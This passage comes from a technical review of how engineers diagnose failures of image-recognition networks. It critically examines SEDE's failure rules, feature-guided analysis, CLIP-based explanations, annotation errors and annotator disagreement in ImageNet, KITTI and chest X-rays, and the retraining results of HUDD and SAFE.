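The search for passing images uses a similar scale. While the network still fails on an image, the score improves as the network becomes more confident. This could steer the search away from a passing image, because a network is usually least certain near the point where its output changes.

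The searches are slow. With IEE-Faces, which needs 20 seconds per image, they took an average of 40 hours for representative images, 20 for failing images and 20 for passing images. With IEE-Humans, at 100 seconds per image, they took 200, 100 and 100 hours. These appear to be times per cluster, because a search that draws 25 images in each of 100 rounds would take about 14 hours even with the faster simulator. The eleven IEE-Humans clusters would then need 4,400 hours, or about six months, on one machine, although engineers could run the searches in parallel.

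SEDE generated representative images for 27 of the 31 clusters. For one of the 27, it then found no failing images, which left 26 clusters to explain. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the people in that cluster's photographs were wearing jewellery, which the simulator can't draw.

### A rule for head-pose failures

SEDE gives the settings of the failing and passing images to PART, an algorithm that learns if-then rules. PART builds part of a decision tree, turns the branch that covers the most images into a rule, sets those images aside and repeats. The result is a list that the reader applies from the top, stopping at the first rule that fits. Fahmy and colleagues give this example, in which HeadPose_Y is how far the head turns sideways and HeadPose_Z is how far it tilts, both in degrees:

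1. If HeadPose_Y > 50.34, the network fails.
2. If HeadPose_Y < 13.34, the network is correct.
3. If HeadPose_Z > 60 and HeadPose_Y > 30, the network fails.
4. If HeadPose_Z ≤ 60, the network is correct.
5. Otherwise, the network fails.

Rule 1 predicts a failure for a head turned 55 degrees, an angle at which the person's left eye is barely visible. For a head turned 40 degrees and not tilted, rules 1 to 3 don't apply and rule 4 predicts a correct output. If the same head tilts 65 degrees, rule 3 predicts a failure.

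Rule 3 changes nothing. With a turn of 20 degrees and a tilt of 65, for example, it doesn't apply, but rule 5 predicts a failure anyway. The whole list therefore reduces to the statement that the network fails if HeadPose_Y is above 50.34, or if HeadPose_Y is at least 13.34 and HeadPose_Z is above 60.

SEDE then adds the condition HeadPose_X > 10, which means that the person is looking up. PART had left this out because it was true of both the failing and the passing images. SEDE takes such conditions from the range of settings among the failing images, so that the rule describes the whole cluster. The limits on turn and tilt separate failures from correct outputs, but the matched images give no reason to think that looking up contributes to the failures.

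SEDE finds at most 25 failing and 25 passing images per cluster, too few to support a limit as precise as 50.34 degrees. PART also pools the images instead of comparing each failing image with its own neighbour, so it loses some of the benefit of matching. If the search produced failing images with similar lighting, for example, lighting could end up in the rule by accident.

### Accuracy inside the rules

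The researchers tested each rule by generating 500 new images with settings chosen at random within the rule's limits. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on random simulator images.

| Network | Random images | Images that fit a rule: average and range across rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 26.0% (2.0–39.2%) |
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | 87.0% | 50.0% (6.2–79.8%) |
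| Head pose, IEE-Humans | 85.2% | 49.2% (34.0–66.6%) |

Accuracy was lower for all 26 rules, and the difference was statistically significant for 25. The largest drop was from 87.0% to 6.2%. The rules identify settings that are difficult for the networks.

Most of the rules, however, predict failure poorly for a single image. For 11 of the 17 head-pose rules, the network was right about more than half of the images that were supposed to make it fail. Something else must also matter, such as a combination of settings that the rule doesn't capture. The comparison with random images also doesn't test where the limits lie. For the example rule, a better test would compare heads turned 48 and 53 degrees with all other settings unchanged.

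It is also unclear how well the rules describe the original photographs, because the networks' accuracy differed greatly between real and simulated images. The landmark network was right on 80.1% of real test images but only 43.2% of simulated ones. The head-pose networks scored about 51% on real images and did much better on simulated ones. SEDE connects the two kinds of image through their heatmaps, which can be similar even when the network fails for different reasons.

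Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic pictures, to make simulator images more realistic during the search. They tested the method in two case studies on a network that labels every pixel. Compared with the alternatives, the method found a larger number of varied images on which the network did worst, and retraining on those images improved accuracy more. More realistic pictures make the failures more believable, but the transformation could also change an important detail, such as a shadow, without changing the recorded settings.

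### Retraining on images that fit the rules

Fahmy and colleagues also retrained each network on 50 new images per rule, along with 5% of the original simulator images and all the real training images. For comparison, they retrained on the same number of simulator images selected by HUDD or generated at random. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on real photographs.

| Network | SEDE | HUDD | Random images |
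|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | +6.1 | −0.1 | −2.7 |
| Head pose, IEE-Faces | +4.5 | −5.9 | −7.3 |
| Head pose, IEE-Humans | +18.7 | +9.6 | +4.5 |

SEDE was the only method that improved all three networks. The methods added the same number of images, so SEDE's advantage must come from which images it added. This is good evidence that the rules contain useful information about failures on real photographs, even if their limits are imprecise.

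The reported gains are probably too high. For every method, the researchers retrained three times, kept the network that scored best on the test images and reported that score, averaged over ten repetitions, which amounts to tuning on the test set. The head-pose photographs also came from only two people, one for training and one for testing, so the gain of 18.7 points may partly reflect the face used for testing. A test of the individual rules would need to measure whether failures decreased in each cluster, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

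### What matched images should show for each cause

SEDE's rules describe the conditions under which a network fails, but they don't identify which of the three causes is responsible. The predictions below follow from the definitions of those causes. Fahmy and colleagues did not test these predictions.

The network should correctly classify images that differ slightly from a borderline failure in either direction. For example, the gaze network labels an eye at 66 degrees "top centre", but that class starts at 67.5 degrees. At 68 degrees the same output is correct. At 60 degrees the network will probably output "top right", which is also correct. The failures should therefore form a thin band around the class limit.

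Failures caused by a training gap should instead stop where similar training images become common. If few training images show heads turned more than 50 degrees, failures should start near 50 degrees and continue beyond it, even for gaze angles in the middle of a class. Engineers can check this by counting the training images on each side of the angle where failures start. After the network is trained on more images of heads turned past that angle, failures should start at a larger one.

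The example head-pose rule fits a training gap better than a borderline case, because the failures continue at all angles above 50.34 degrees. But one eye is barely visible at those angles, so the images may not contain enough information.

If a failure is caused by a missing class, the search should find no similar image that the network gets right while the true state stays the same. The gaze network has no class for closed eyes, so its output would be wrong however engineers varied the lighting, the head angle or the shape of the closed eye. The search should find an image the network gets right only once the eye opens.

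An automatic search could easily miss the fact that closed eyes need their own class, because the network will sometimes match a closed eye's arbitrary gaze label by luck and the search will record a passing image. To avoid that, engineers would have to define the true state separately from the label and count every closed eye as a failure. SEDE's search could also accept an open eye as the passing neighbour. PART might then produce an accurate rule, such as "fails when the eyelid opening is below 20 pixels", but the engineer would still have to notice that the class is missing. Failing to find a passing image doesn't prove that a class is missing, because the search may have stopped too early.

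### Rules based on neurons

Feature-guided analysis also produces if-then rules, but their conditions are on neuron values instead of simulator settings. The method records each neuron's response to a set of images and trains a decision tree on these values to predict whether a feature, such as a pedestrian, is present. A rule might be that the feature is present when one neuron's value is at most 0.68 and another's is at most 0.34.

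*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) compares results for four image collections. Precision is the share of rule-matching images that have the feature, and recall is the share of images with the feature that match the rule.

| Images | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Airport runways | 77% | 62% |
| Driving scenes | 74% | 32% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 60% |
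| Lymphoma tissue | 99.4% | 46% |

The runway and driving results come from the original study. Formica and colleagues could not repeat that work because the runway data belong to Boeing and the original researchers had not shared their retrained driving network. They used images of digits and tissue instead, where the task is easier. Most of the features were classes the network had already learned to recognise, or groups of those classes. For the tissue, they also kept only image patches that a network had classified with a score above 95%, which removes many of the uncertain cases that matter for studying failures.

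The low recall means a single rule misses many images. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) combines up to ten rules for each feature to address this. This raised average recall on the digits from 60% to 85%, and on the tissue from 54% to 85% for one network, while precision fell by less than one point. But the combined rules are hard to read. Reaching about 95% recall on the digits took an average of 780 conditions on neurons, compared with about 20 for a single rule.

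These rules predict whether a feature is present, not why the network failed, but they could help with a diagnosis. If a photograph shows a pedestrian but matches none of the rules for "pedestrian present", the network may not have detected the person at all. However, the rules' recall for that feature in the driving scenes is 35%, so a missing match is very weak evidence.

### Explanations from vision-language models

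Researchers can use a vision-language model to describe a failure in ordinary words, without a simulator or measurements of individual neurons. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to examine a classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They learned a mapping from the classifier's internal features to CLIP's, so that they could use CLIP to interpret what the classifier had extracted from an image.

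If CLIP names the right class from those features, the classifier has extracted the necessary information and the error is probably in its last layer, which chooses the class. If CLIP names the wrong class, the error is probably in an earlier layer. The classifier got 163 test images wrong. CLIP could identify 145 of them from the photograph itself, and the method attributed 84 of these errors to the last layer and 61 to earlier layers.

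To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. When they damaged neurons throughout the earlier layers, the method attributed 91% of the errors to those layers, and when they damaged the last layer, it attributed 98% of the errors to that layer. But when they damaged only one block of the earlier layers, it wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the last layer.

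The researchers also used a list of 18 concepts to compare failing images with passing images of the same class. For trucks, the largest differences often involved "wheels" and "text", which suggests that the network handled these features poorly. The evidence is thin because only eight of the truck errors came from the earlier layers. The researchers also did not match the passing trucks to the failing ones, so the failing photographs might differ in other ways, such as being taken from the front, where the wheels are harder to see.

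### Causes outside the vocabulary

A rule can include only the features available to the method. SEDE could not describe jewellery because the simulator had no setting for it, and Hu and colleagues could not have found a problem with fog because none of their 18 concepts covers it. If the true cause is not among the available features, the method may find no explanation, or it may return a feature that tends to occur with the cause.

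*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* describes images using a fixed set of terms from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work. CLIP labels each image with these terms, and an algorithm searches for combinations of labels with many failures. According to the study, methods without a fixed set of terms could find more novel weaknesses, but their descriptions were often too vague to act on.

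Even with a suitable vocabulary, wrong labels can produce misleading results. In one test, a classifier had to recognise people in 202,599 photographs of celebrities. With CLIP's uncorrected labels, the classifier appeared to do worst on people with hats and pale skin. CLIP was unreliable at judging pale skin, and the finding disappeared after the researchers corrected for its errors, which they estimated by checking 60 images for each attribute. The correction also made a real weakness clearer. The classifier failed on 69% of women wearing hats, but the estimated rate was 38% before the correction and 61% after it.

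The root cause may be the way the classes are defined rather than the hats. The classifier often labelled these photographs "artifact", its class for man-made objects, which include hats. Both classes fit the picture, but the test accepted only "person". More training photographs of people in hats might help, but so might changing the classes so that one image can have two correct labels.

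## Studies of human judgement: engineers, experts and annotators

Whether a method produces clusters, rules or descriptions, a person still has to look at the images and judge why the network failed. Several studies have measured how well people do this. In others, people checked the recorded answers and found many of them wrong.

### Recognising what a cluster has in common

In their 2022 study of SAFE, Attaoui and colleagues gave an online questionnaire to 19 doctoral students at the universities of Luxembourg and Ottawa. Most knew the basics of machine learning, and a few worked on safety-related topics. Each student saw three randomly chosen clusters, one each from the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks. One cluster appeared as 5 images, one as 10 and one as 15.

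For each cluster, the students ticked what the images had in common on a list of 21 descriptions, such as "The eyes are looking middle centre", or chose "None of the above". An answer was correct if it matched the unsafe value the researchers had assigned to the cluster from its simulator settings.

| Images shown | Gaze | Drowsiness | Head pose | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 100% | 89% |
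| 10 | 88% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| 15 | 67% | 86% | 67% | 74% |

The overall figures correspond to 17, 16 and 14 correct answers out of 19 for sets of 5, 10 and 15 images. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 1 for 5 images against 10, and p = 0.4 for 5 against 15). Attaoui and colleagues suggest that a larger set is more tiring to study and more likely to include images without the common feature. They conclude that five images per cluster are enough, and their estimates of how much work clustering saves assume this. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because there were so few answers. The 95% confidence interval for 17 out of 19 runs from about 69% to 97%.

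The questionnaire tested whether students could recognise the right answer in a list, which engineers with a new set of failures do not have. A student who noticed something unlisted, such as white teeth in a head-pose cluster, could only have ticked "None of the above". Twelve of the 21 descriptions have the eyes or face between two directions, as in a borderline case. Only one describes a missing class (eyes looking at the middle centre), and none describes anything absent from the training data.

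The students were not safety engineers, and Attaoui and colleagues expect experienced engineers to do better. That seems likely for recognition, but it doesn't show how well engineers would do without the list.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could identify where a network fails. They showed 15 participants groups of photographs in which the network had often failed to detect an object. The participants described in their own words where they thought the network did badly. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description and measured whether the network did worse on them.

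Participants were right more often when they saw groups of failures from two automatic methods than when they saw a random sample of failures. But different people often described the same group differently. The number of images, out of 20, that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct, although a study of this size could miss a weak link. For example, most images in a group might show stop signs in snow even if the network handles snow as well as any other weather.

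This casts doubt on manual inspection, a common way of checking clusters. *CAFD* relies on inspections by earlier researchers to support its assumption that each cluster has a single root cause.

### An expert review of ImageNet mistakes

Experts can also examine failures one by one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a leading network of the time made on 20,000 ImageNet photographs. These mistakes remained even though earlier experts had listed several acceptable classes for many of the photographs.

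The researchers formed a panel of five. They looked up class definitions, compared other photographs of the same class and searched the web. For predictions that nobody had reviewed before, each member voted separately, and the panel discussed any prediction on which the vote was not unanimous. In one case, the network had labelled a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of the city's taxis and accepted the prediction.

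The panel removed 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%) because the network's prediction was acceptable, the case was unclear or the recorded label was faulty. In the example behind the study's title, the network predicted "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". The panel sorted the other 378 mistakes into four categories.

| Panel's category | Mistakes | Example | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|---|
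| Fine-grained confusion | 242 (64.0%) | Wall clock classified as a sundial | Borderline case or training gap |
| Similar object outside the class set | 54 (14.3%) | Chinchilla classified as a hamster | Incomplete class definition |
| Spurious correlation | 52 (13.8%) | Desk and monitor classified as a desktop computer, with no computer in view | Often a training gap |
| Unusual example of its class | 30 (7.9%) | Stove classified as a hamper | Training gap |

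The last column is an interpretation, since the panel did not use these causes as categories. A confusion between two dog breeds is a borderline case if the photograph doesn't show the features that distinguish them. If a breeder could tell them apart from the photograph, the network probably needed more examples. Some fine-grained confusions come from vague classes, such as "bake shop", which covers both bakeries and baked goods.

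The chinchilla photograph is only partly an example of an incomplete class definition. ImageNet has no chinchilla class, but the photograph also showed a syringe and was labelled "syringe", so a correct answer was available to the network.

One of the spurious correlations looks more like a training gap. The network classified a hammer as a shovel, and the ten most similar images in the dataset all showed shovels standing upright outdoors. No other hammer in the test images stood upright or was outdoors.

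The panel rated about 41% of the 378 mistakes as "major", meaning they would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes. The researchers collected 68 major mistakes that at least three of four networks had made. Another network, which they had not used to choose the images, classified 42 of the 68 correctly. Those 42 images must therefore have contained enough information to classify them, so they are unlikely to be borderline cases.

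The panel's categories still depend on judgement. Vasudevan and colleagues say that some images could fit more than one category and that they are not experts on animal species. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes such reviews as slow and prone to inconsistency, and automates the sorting. It finds that severe errors make up a much smaller share of all errors in more accurate networks, whereas the panel found no significant difference in severity between the two networks it compared.

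### Label errors among the failures

Part of the problem is that many ImageNet labels are wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, and 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes.

Label errors are even more common among failures, because they make correct answers count as wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this with the new ImageNet labels and a slightly different definition of an error. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all images, 28% of those that one common network got wrong, and 61% of those that all 66 tested networks got wrong.

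Guo relates these shares with the formula

θ = π × c / f

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the failures, π is their share among all images, f is the share of images that fail, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that fail. The 66 networks all failed on 3.8% of the images, so c is 0.61 × 3.8 / 11.1, or about 21%. The same calculation for correctly labelled images gives about 1.7%. A wrongly labelled image was therefore about 12 times as likely to defeat all 66 networks.

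Engineers who cluster failures on real photographs should therefore check the labels before diagnosing the failures. Label problems are worse among images that several networks get wrong. In Guo's test, of the images that all 66 networks got wrong, only 11% had a correct label and showed a single labelled object, with no network naming anything actually present.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, which people then checked. It estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets.

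Driving images are harder because annotators must also find and outline each object. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four datasets, including the street scenes in KITTI and Cityscapes. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348. Many of the new objects were small or in areas that the original annotators had deliberately left out. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators identified with high agreement, only 961 had been missing from the original labels, while 2,174 had badly placed outlines.

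These gaps can make a correct detection look like a false alarm. With the new labels, one general-purpose detector's score on KITTI rose from 29.2 to 39.4 out of 100, probably because many detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects. The score of a detector trained on the original KITTI labels fell from 74.7 to 26.7.

Penquitt and colleagues also tested three methods for finding label errors. All three did worse than simply ranking a detector's apparent false alarms by its confidence. At its best setting, this ranking found 62% of the errors in KITTI, and 57% of the objects it flagged had real label errors. In Cityscapes, the figures were 44% and 28%. Earlier tests had mostly used artificial errors, on which such methods had done well.

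### Annotator disagreement as evidence

Asking several people to label the same image can help diagnose errors as well as find them, because people should disagree on the label for a borderline case but agree when the cause is a training gap or a missing class.

Annotators are less likely to all agree on an ambiguous image by chance when there are more of them. If each is equally likely to choose either of two classes, five annotators will all agree one time in 16, and eleven will all agree one time in 1,024.

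#### How the question affects the answers

People may also disagree because the question is unclear. An earlier study of KITTI, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2025), first asked 11 annotators whether an object was a pedestrian, then replaced that question with two others, whether it was a real human and what the person was doing. Annotators might all see a person sitting on a wall, for example, but disagree about whether that person is a pedestrian. Asking two separate questions shows that the disagreement comes from the definition of "pedestrian" rather than from the image.

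The average width of the confidence interval for each object's label fell from 0.41 to 0.29. Some of this improvement must come from having 22 answers instead of 11, so it doesn't show how much the wording helped. The cheapest approach, with the single question, introduced several hundred new label errors.

Showing annotators the recorded label may also lead them to agree on a wrong answer. In the 2026 study, annotators saw a suggested class for each object. For kitchen objects in everyday photographs, the suggestion raised that class's share of the votes by an average of 16.8 percentage points. There was no such increase in KITTI.

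Annotators in the 2026 study could also choose "can't solve" for objects that were ambiguous or unrecognisable. This option doesn't distinguish borderline cases from missing classes, because it might be chosen both by an annotator who can't tell a van from a car and by one who clearly sees an animal but has no class for it. To test for a missing class, engineers need separate options for "I can't tell" and "I can tell, but no class fits".

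ImageNet annotators could record that no listed object was present. Volkov and colleagues found no listed object in 3.8% of the images, while *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports about 5% for the 625 of 1,000 classes it covers. These images are direct evidence of situations outside the class set.

Volkov and colleagues had to revise their class definitions repeatedly as annotators asked questions such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) also identifies ambiguous or incomplete guidelines as a source of disagreement. Labelling can also require expert knowledge. One ImageNet photograph of a sidewinder was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from it. The annotators identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist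 in Utah.

#### Disagreement between radiologists

Experts disagree even about common medical findings. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) analyses 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read independently. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, all five marked it present in 32 images and absent in 200. They disagreed on the other 268.

In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees, with 2 to 36 readers per image. They used these readings to train a model that predicts disagreement directly from an image. This suggests that some images are more open to dispute than others, but it doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from an ambiguous image or a vague label.

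Annotators' votes would split over a vague label much as they would over a borderline image, but a clearer definition might remove the disagreement. A split vote is therefore good evidence that the recorded answer is uncertain, but weaker evidence of aleatoric uncertainty in the image. To distinguish the two causes, engineers also need to ask annotators why they chose their answers.

None of these studies tests the prediction for training gaps, because none compares agreement with the number of similar training images. The major ImageNet mistakes fit the prediction, since people found the correct answer obvious, but a network can also miss an obvious answer for reasons other than a training gap.

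### Subgroups hidden inside one label

Annotators can agree on a label that is correct but too broad. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist who examined its mistakes noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

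The researchers then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was present. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, but about 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated.

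Seeing why the drain mattered required medical knowledge. A simple clustering method also found the pattern, with drains in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one. Other subgroups may be harder to see. Halimi and colleagues warn of failures that depend on subtle differences, not included in medical records, in how a machine took the image.

#### Class definition or training gap?

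Oakden-Rayner and colleagues blame an incomplete set of labels. A single "pneumothorax" label covers both treated and untreated patients, although the difference is vital to a doctor. Training on this label does not favour signs of air around the lung over the easily visible drain in treated patients. The single label also prevents engineers from measuring the network's performance on each group separately. *Beyond Metadata* points out that methods for training a network to do well on its worst subgroup usually need someone to define the subgroups first.

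An untreated pneumothorax is still a pneumothorax, so the correct label was already clear and the failure can be seen as a training gap. If the training images resembled the test images, only about a fifth of the positive examples had no drain. More positive examples without a drain could teach the network to recognise the condition itself. Images of patients with a drain but no remaining pneumothorax would also help, by making the drain a less reliable clue.

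Under the definitions used here, this failure is better described as a training gap, because a class is missing only when no available answer is correct. The broad label mainly explains why the failure stayed hidden in the test results. But there were some untreated cases, though they were scarce, and the misleading drain probably mattered as much as their scarcity.

Two other datasets in the study show that rarity alone doesn't determine how well a network performs on a subgroup. In a set of hip X-rays, the network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total. It found 95.7% of subtrochanteric fractures (those just below the hip), which were slightly rarer but not necessarily subtle.

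The other dataset labels X-rays of arms and hands as either "normal" or "abnormal". The AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. A shortage of images is unlikely to explain the lower AUC, since degenerative joint disease was the more common of the two. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. More images labelled in the same way would add more of the same errors to the training set.

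## Retraining and redesign as tests of a diagnosis

Correcting the labels of those X-rays and retraining the network would show how much the labels contributed to the failures. Engineers can test other diagnoses in the same way, because the remedy that matches a correct diagnosis should reduce the failures. The HUDD and SAFE studies tested one remedy, retraining on more images. The evidence for the other main remedy, changing what the network can output, comes mostly from recent work on other driving systems.

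### How HUDD and SAFE choose new images

Both methods start with a pool of new images and select a small part of it for people to label. For the gaze network, the pool contained 72,500 images from the same simulator. HUDD compares the heatmap of each new image with those of the failing test images and assigns the new image to the cluster that contains the closest one. Every image is closest to some cluster, even if the network handles it well, so HUDD limits the number of images that each cluster receives:

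U_i = |T| × s × (1 − a) × |C_i| / |C|

Here |T| is the number of test images, a is the network's accuracy on them, |C_i| is the number of failing images in cluster i, and |C| is the total number of failing images. The factor s depends on how many images the engineers can label, and Fahmy and colleagues set it to 0.3. Since |T| × (1 − a) is the number of failures, the formula simplifies to 0.3 × |C_i|, so a cluster of 537 gaze failures would receive about 161 new images. HUDD takes the closest images first. If an image's closest cluster is full, HUDD assigns it to the next closest one.

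HUDD then balances the clusters by duplicating randomly chosen images until each cluster is as large as the largest. For gaze, the published totals imply that the largest cluster received 262 images, so the cluster of 161 would gain 101 copies. The 16 clusters then hold 4,192 images, 1,615 of them distinct. HUDD retrains the network on these images and the original training set, starting from the existing weights. Keeping the original images helps prevent the network from getting worse at what it already does well.

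SAFE selects about the same number of images but compares them by their VGG-16 features. It assigns each new image to the cluster with the nearest core point, then selects the images closest to the core points, taking a larger share from clusters with more new images. If no new image resembles a cluster, SAFE selects none for it, whereas HUDD still selects poor matches.

Neither procedure uses the engineers' diagnosis. Fahmy and colleagues write that inspecting the clusters has "no bearing on the later steps". They recommend changing the network when a class is missing, yet HUDD still selects new images for a cluster of closed eyes, whose gaze labels are arbitrary. Balancing then gives these images as much weight as those from any other cluster. Retraining therefore tests how the methods select images, and only indirectly tests the engineers' conclusions about the clusters.

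### Accuracy before and after retraining

The two studies retrained the gaze, drowsiness, head-pose and landmark networks, as well as two networks that process real photographs, one to recognise traffic signs and the other to decide whether a person is wearing eyeglasses. Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two simple baselines that choose the same number of images at random for labelling. One baseline retrains on all of these images, and the other only on those the network gets wrong. Both baselines duplicate images until they have as many as HUDD.

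| Network | Before | Better baseline | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 percentage points and SAFE by 0.79 to 34.18. But HUDD beat the better baseline by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. For head pose, landmarks, traffic signs and eyeglasses, random selection achieved at least 94% of HUDD's gain, so most of the improvement in these networks came from extra data and further training rather than from the clusters.

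Even the small lead that HUDD and SAFE have over the baselines may be overstated. Unlike the baselines, they choose new images that resemble failures in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on that same test set. A second test set, not used to choose images, would give a fairer comparison.

Gaze is the exception, because both baselines made the network slightly worse. Extra data alone can't explain HUDD's gain there, so the choice of images probably mattered. However, a randomly chosen HUDD run beat a randomly chosen baseline run only about 71% of the time.

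The baselines also don't separate the effect of new images from the effect of longer training. For head pose, the new images showed two faces absent from both the training and test sets. The network got an average of 12.7 of 481 random images of these faces wrong, an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 56% on the face in the test set. In one baseline, the only new images were copies of the 13 or so it got wrong, yet accuracy still rose by 22.66 points. So few images could hardly fill a large training gap. Training for the same time on the original images alone would show how much of the gain required new data.

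### From percentage points to failures

Percentage points make networks with different starting accuracies hard to compare. The share of failures that retraining removed is

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before).

For head pose with HUDD, this is 24.06 / 55.93, or 43%.

| Network | Failures before | Removed by the better baseline | Removed by HUDD | Removed by SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
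| Gaze | 5,371 | −4% | 7% | 20% |
| Drowsiness | 506 | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 41% | 43% | 46% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 79% | 81% | 82% |

HUDD removed about 370 gaze failures and SAFE about 1,050. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the small gain for gaze to the network's high starting accuracy, which left little room for improvement. High starting accuracy explains the small gain in percentage points, but not why so many of the failures remained. The eyeglasses network's failures fell by four fifths, and it ended up more accurate than the gaze network.

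### Do the results fit the diagnoses?

The gaze result is what we would expect if most of the failures were borderline cases or images that fit no class. Eyes at a threshold, closed eyes and eyes looking straight ahead would still cause failures no matter how many images were added. If all the failures were near thresholds, the earlier formula implies that HUDD's retraining reduced the network's angle error from about 2.3 to 2.1 degrees, and SAFE's reduced it to about 1.8.

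The head-pose result fits a training gap. The network had learned from only six faces, and adding two more removed over 40% of its failures on another face. Fahmy and colleagues consider this situation realistic and compare it to a driving system whose training set contains no e-scooters.

Both results have other possible explanations. The gaze network already had 61,063 training images, and the new ones came from the same simulator with the same range of settings, so they may have added little information. The drowsiness network also has to place a threshold, between open and closed eyes, but it started with only 1,704 training images. Retraining removed more than half of its failures, so new data can evidently remove many failures near a threshold when the training set is small. The head-pose network succeeded on the two added faces, which suggests that something about the test face was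 unusual, such as the visible teeth, and that unfamiliar faces were not a problem in general.

Both studies report only overall accuracy after retraining, so the published figures can't settle the question. A net drop of 370 gaze failures could mean that 370 near-threshold failures disappeared, or that 600 disappeared and 230 new failures appeared elsewhere. SEDE's retraining results have the same limitation.

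A proper test would count the failures of each type before and after retraining. If the diagnoses are right, the remaining near-threshold failures should lie closer to the thresholds, and failures on closed eyes should be as common as before. A prediction that happens to match a closed eye's arbitrary label should not count as correct. In the head-pose network, failures on images with visible teeth should become less common only if the new training images show teeth.

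### Adding a class

A new class lets the network give a correct answer that it could not give before, but engineers have to decide where the class begins and ends. In *MicroVision*, Rasch and Pai (2026) trained detectors to distinguish e-scooter riders from pedestrians and cyclists. From a distance, a person on an e-scooter can look like a pedestrian but move as fast as a cyclist. Waymo's labelling rules, which *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces, count someone on a kick scooter as a pedestrian. A detector that follows those rules would pass its test even if another part of the car predicted that the rider would move at walking speed.

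Rasch and Pai labelled 34,866 objects in street images from Gothenburg. Their best detector scored 88.9 out of 100 for e-scooter riders, 81.3 for cyclists and 62.9 for pedestrians. The score is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The detector could clearly learn the new e-scooter rider class, but they did not train one without it for comparison, so the scores don't show how many failures adding the class removed.

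The new classes also create new borderline cases. A person riding a bicycle, or getting on one, is a cyclist, but a person pushing one counts as two objects, a pedestrian and a bicycle. One detector found these pedestrians but sometimes reported a cyclist as well. Annotators agreed less about parked vehicles than about riders. Their agreement was 0.73 for parked e-scooters and 0.94 for e-scooter riders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

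Adding a class to a trained network can make it worse at recognizing the old classes. Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CL3DOD* with a detector that uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They first trained it on cars, trailers and construction vehicles in nuScenes, a driving dataset, and then on buses, trucks and pedestrians.

| Training on the second group | mAP, first group | mAP, second group |
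|---|---|---|
| None yet | 46.28 | – |
| New labels only | 8.18 | 58.48 |
| CL3DOD | 45.88 | 68.79 |
| Both groups together | 50.07 | 69.81 |

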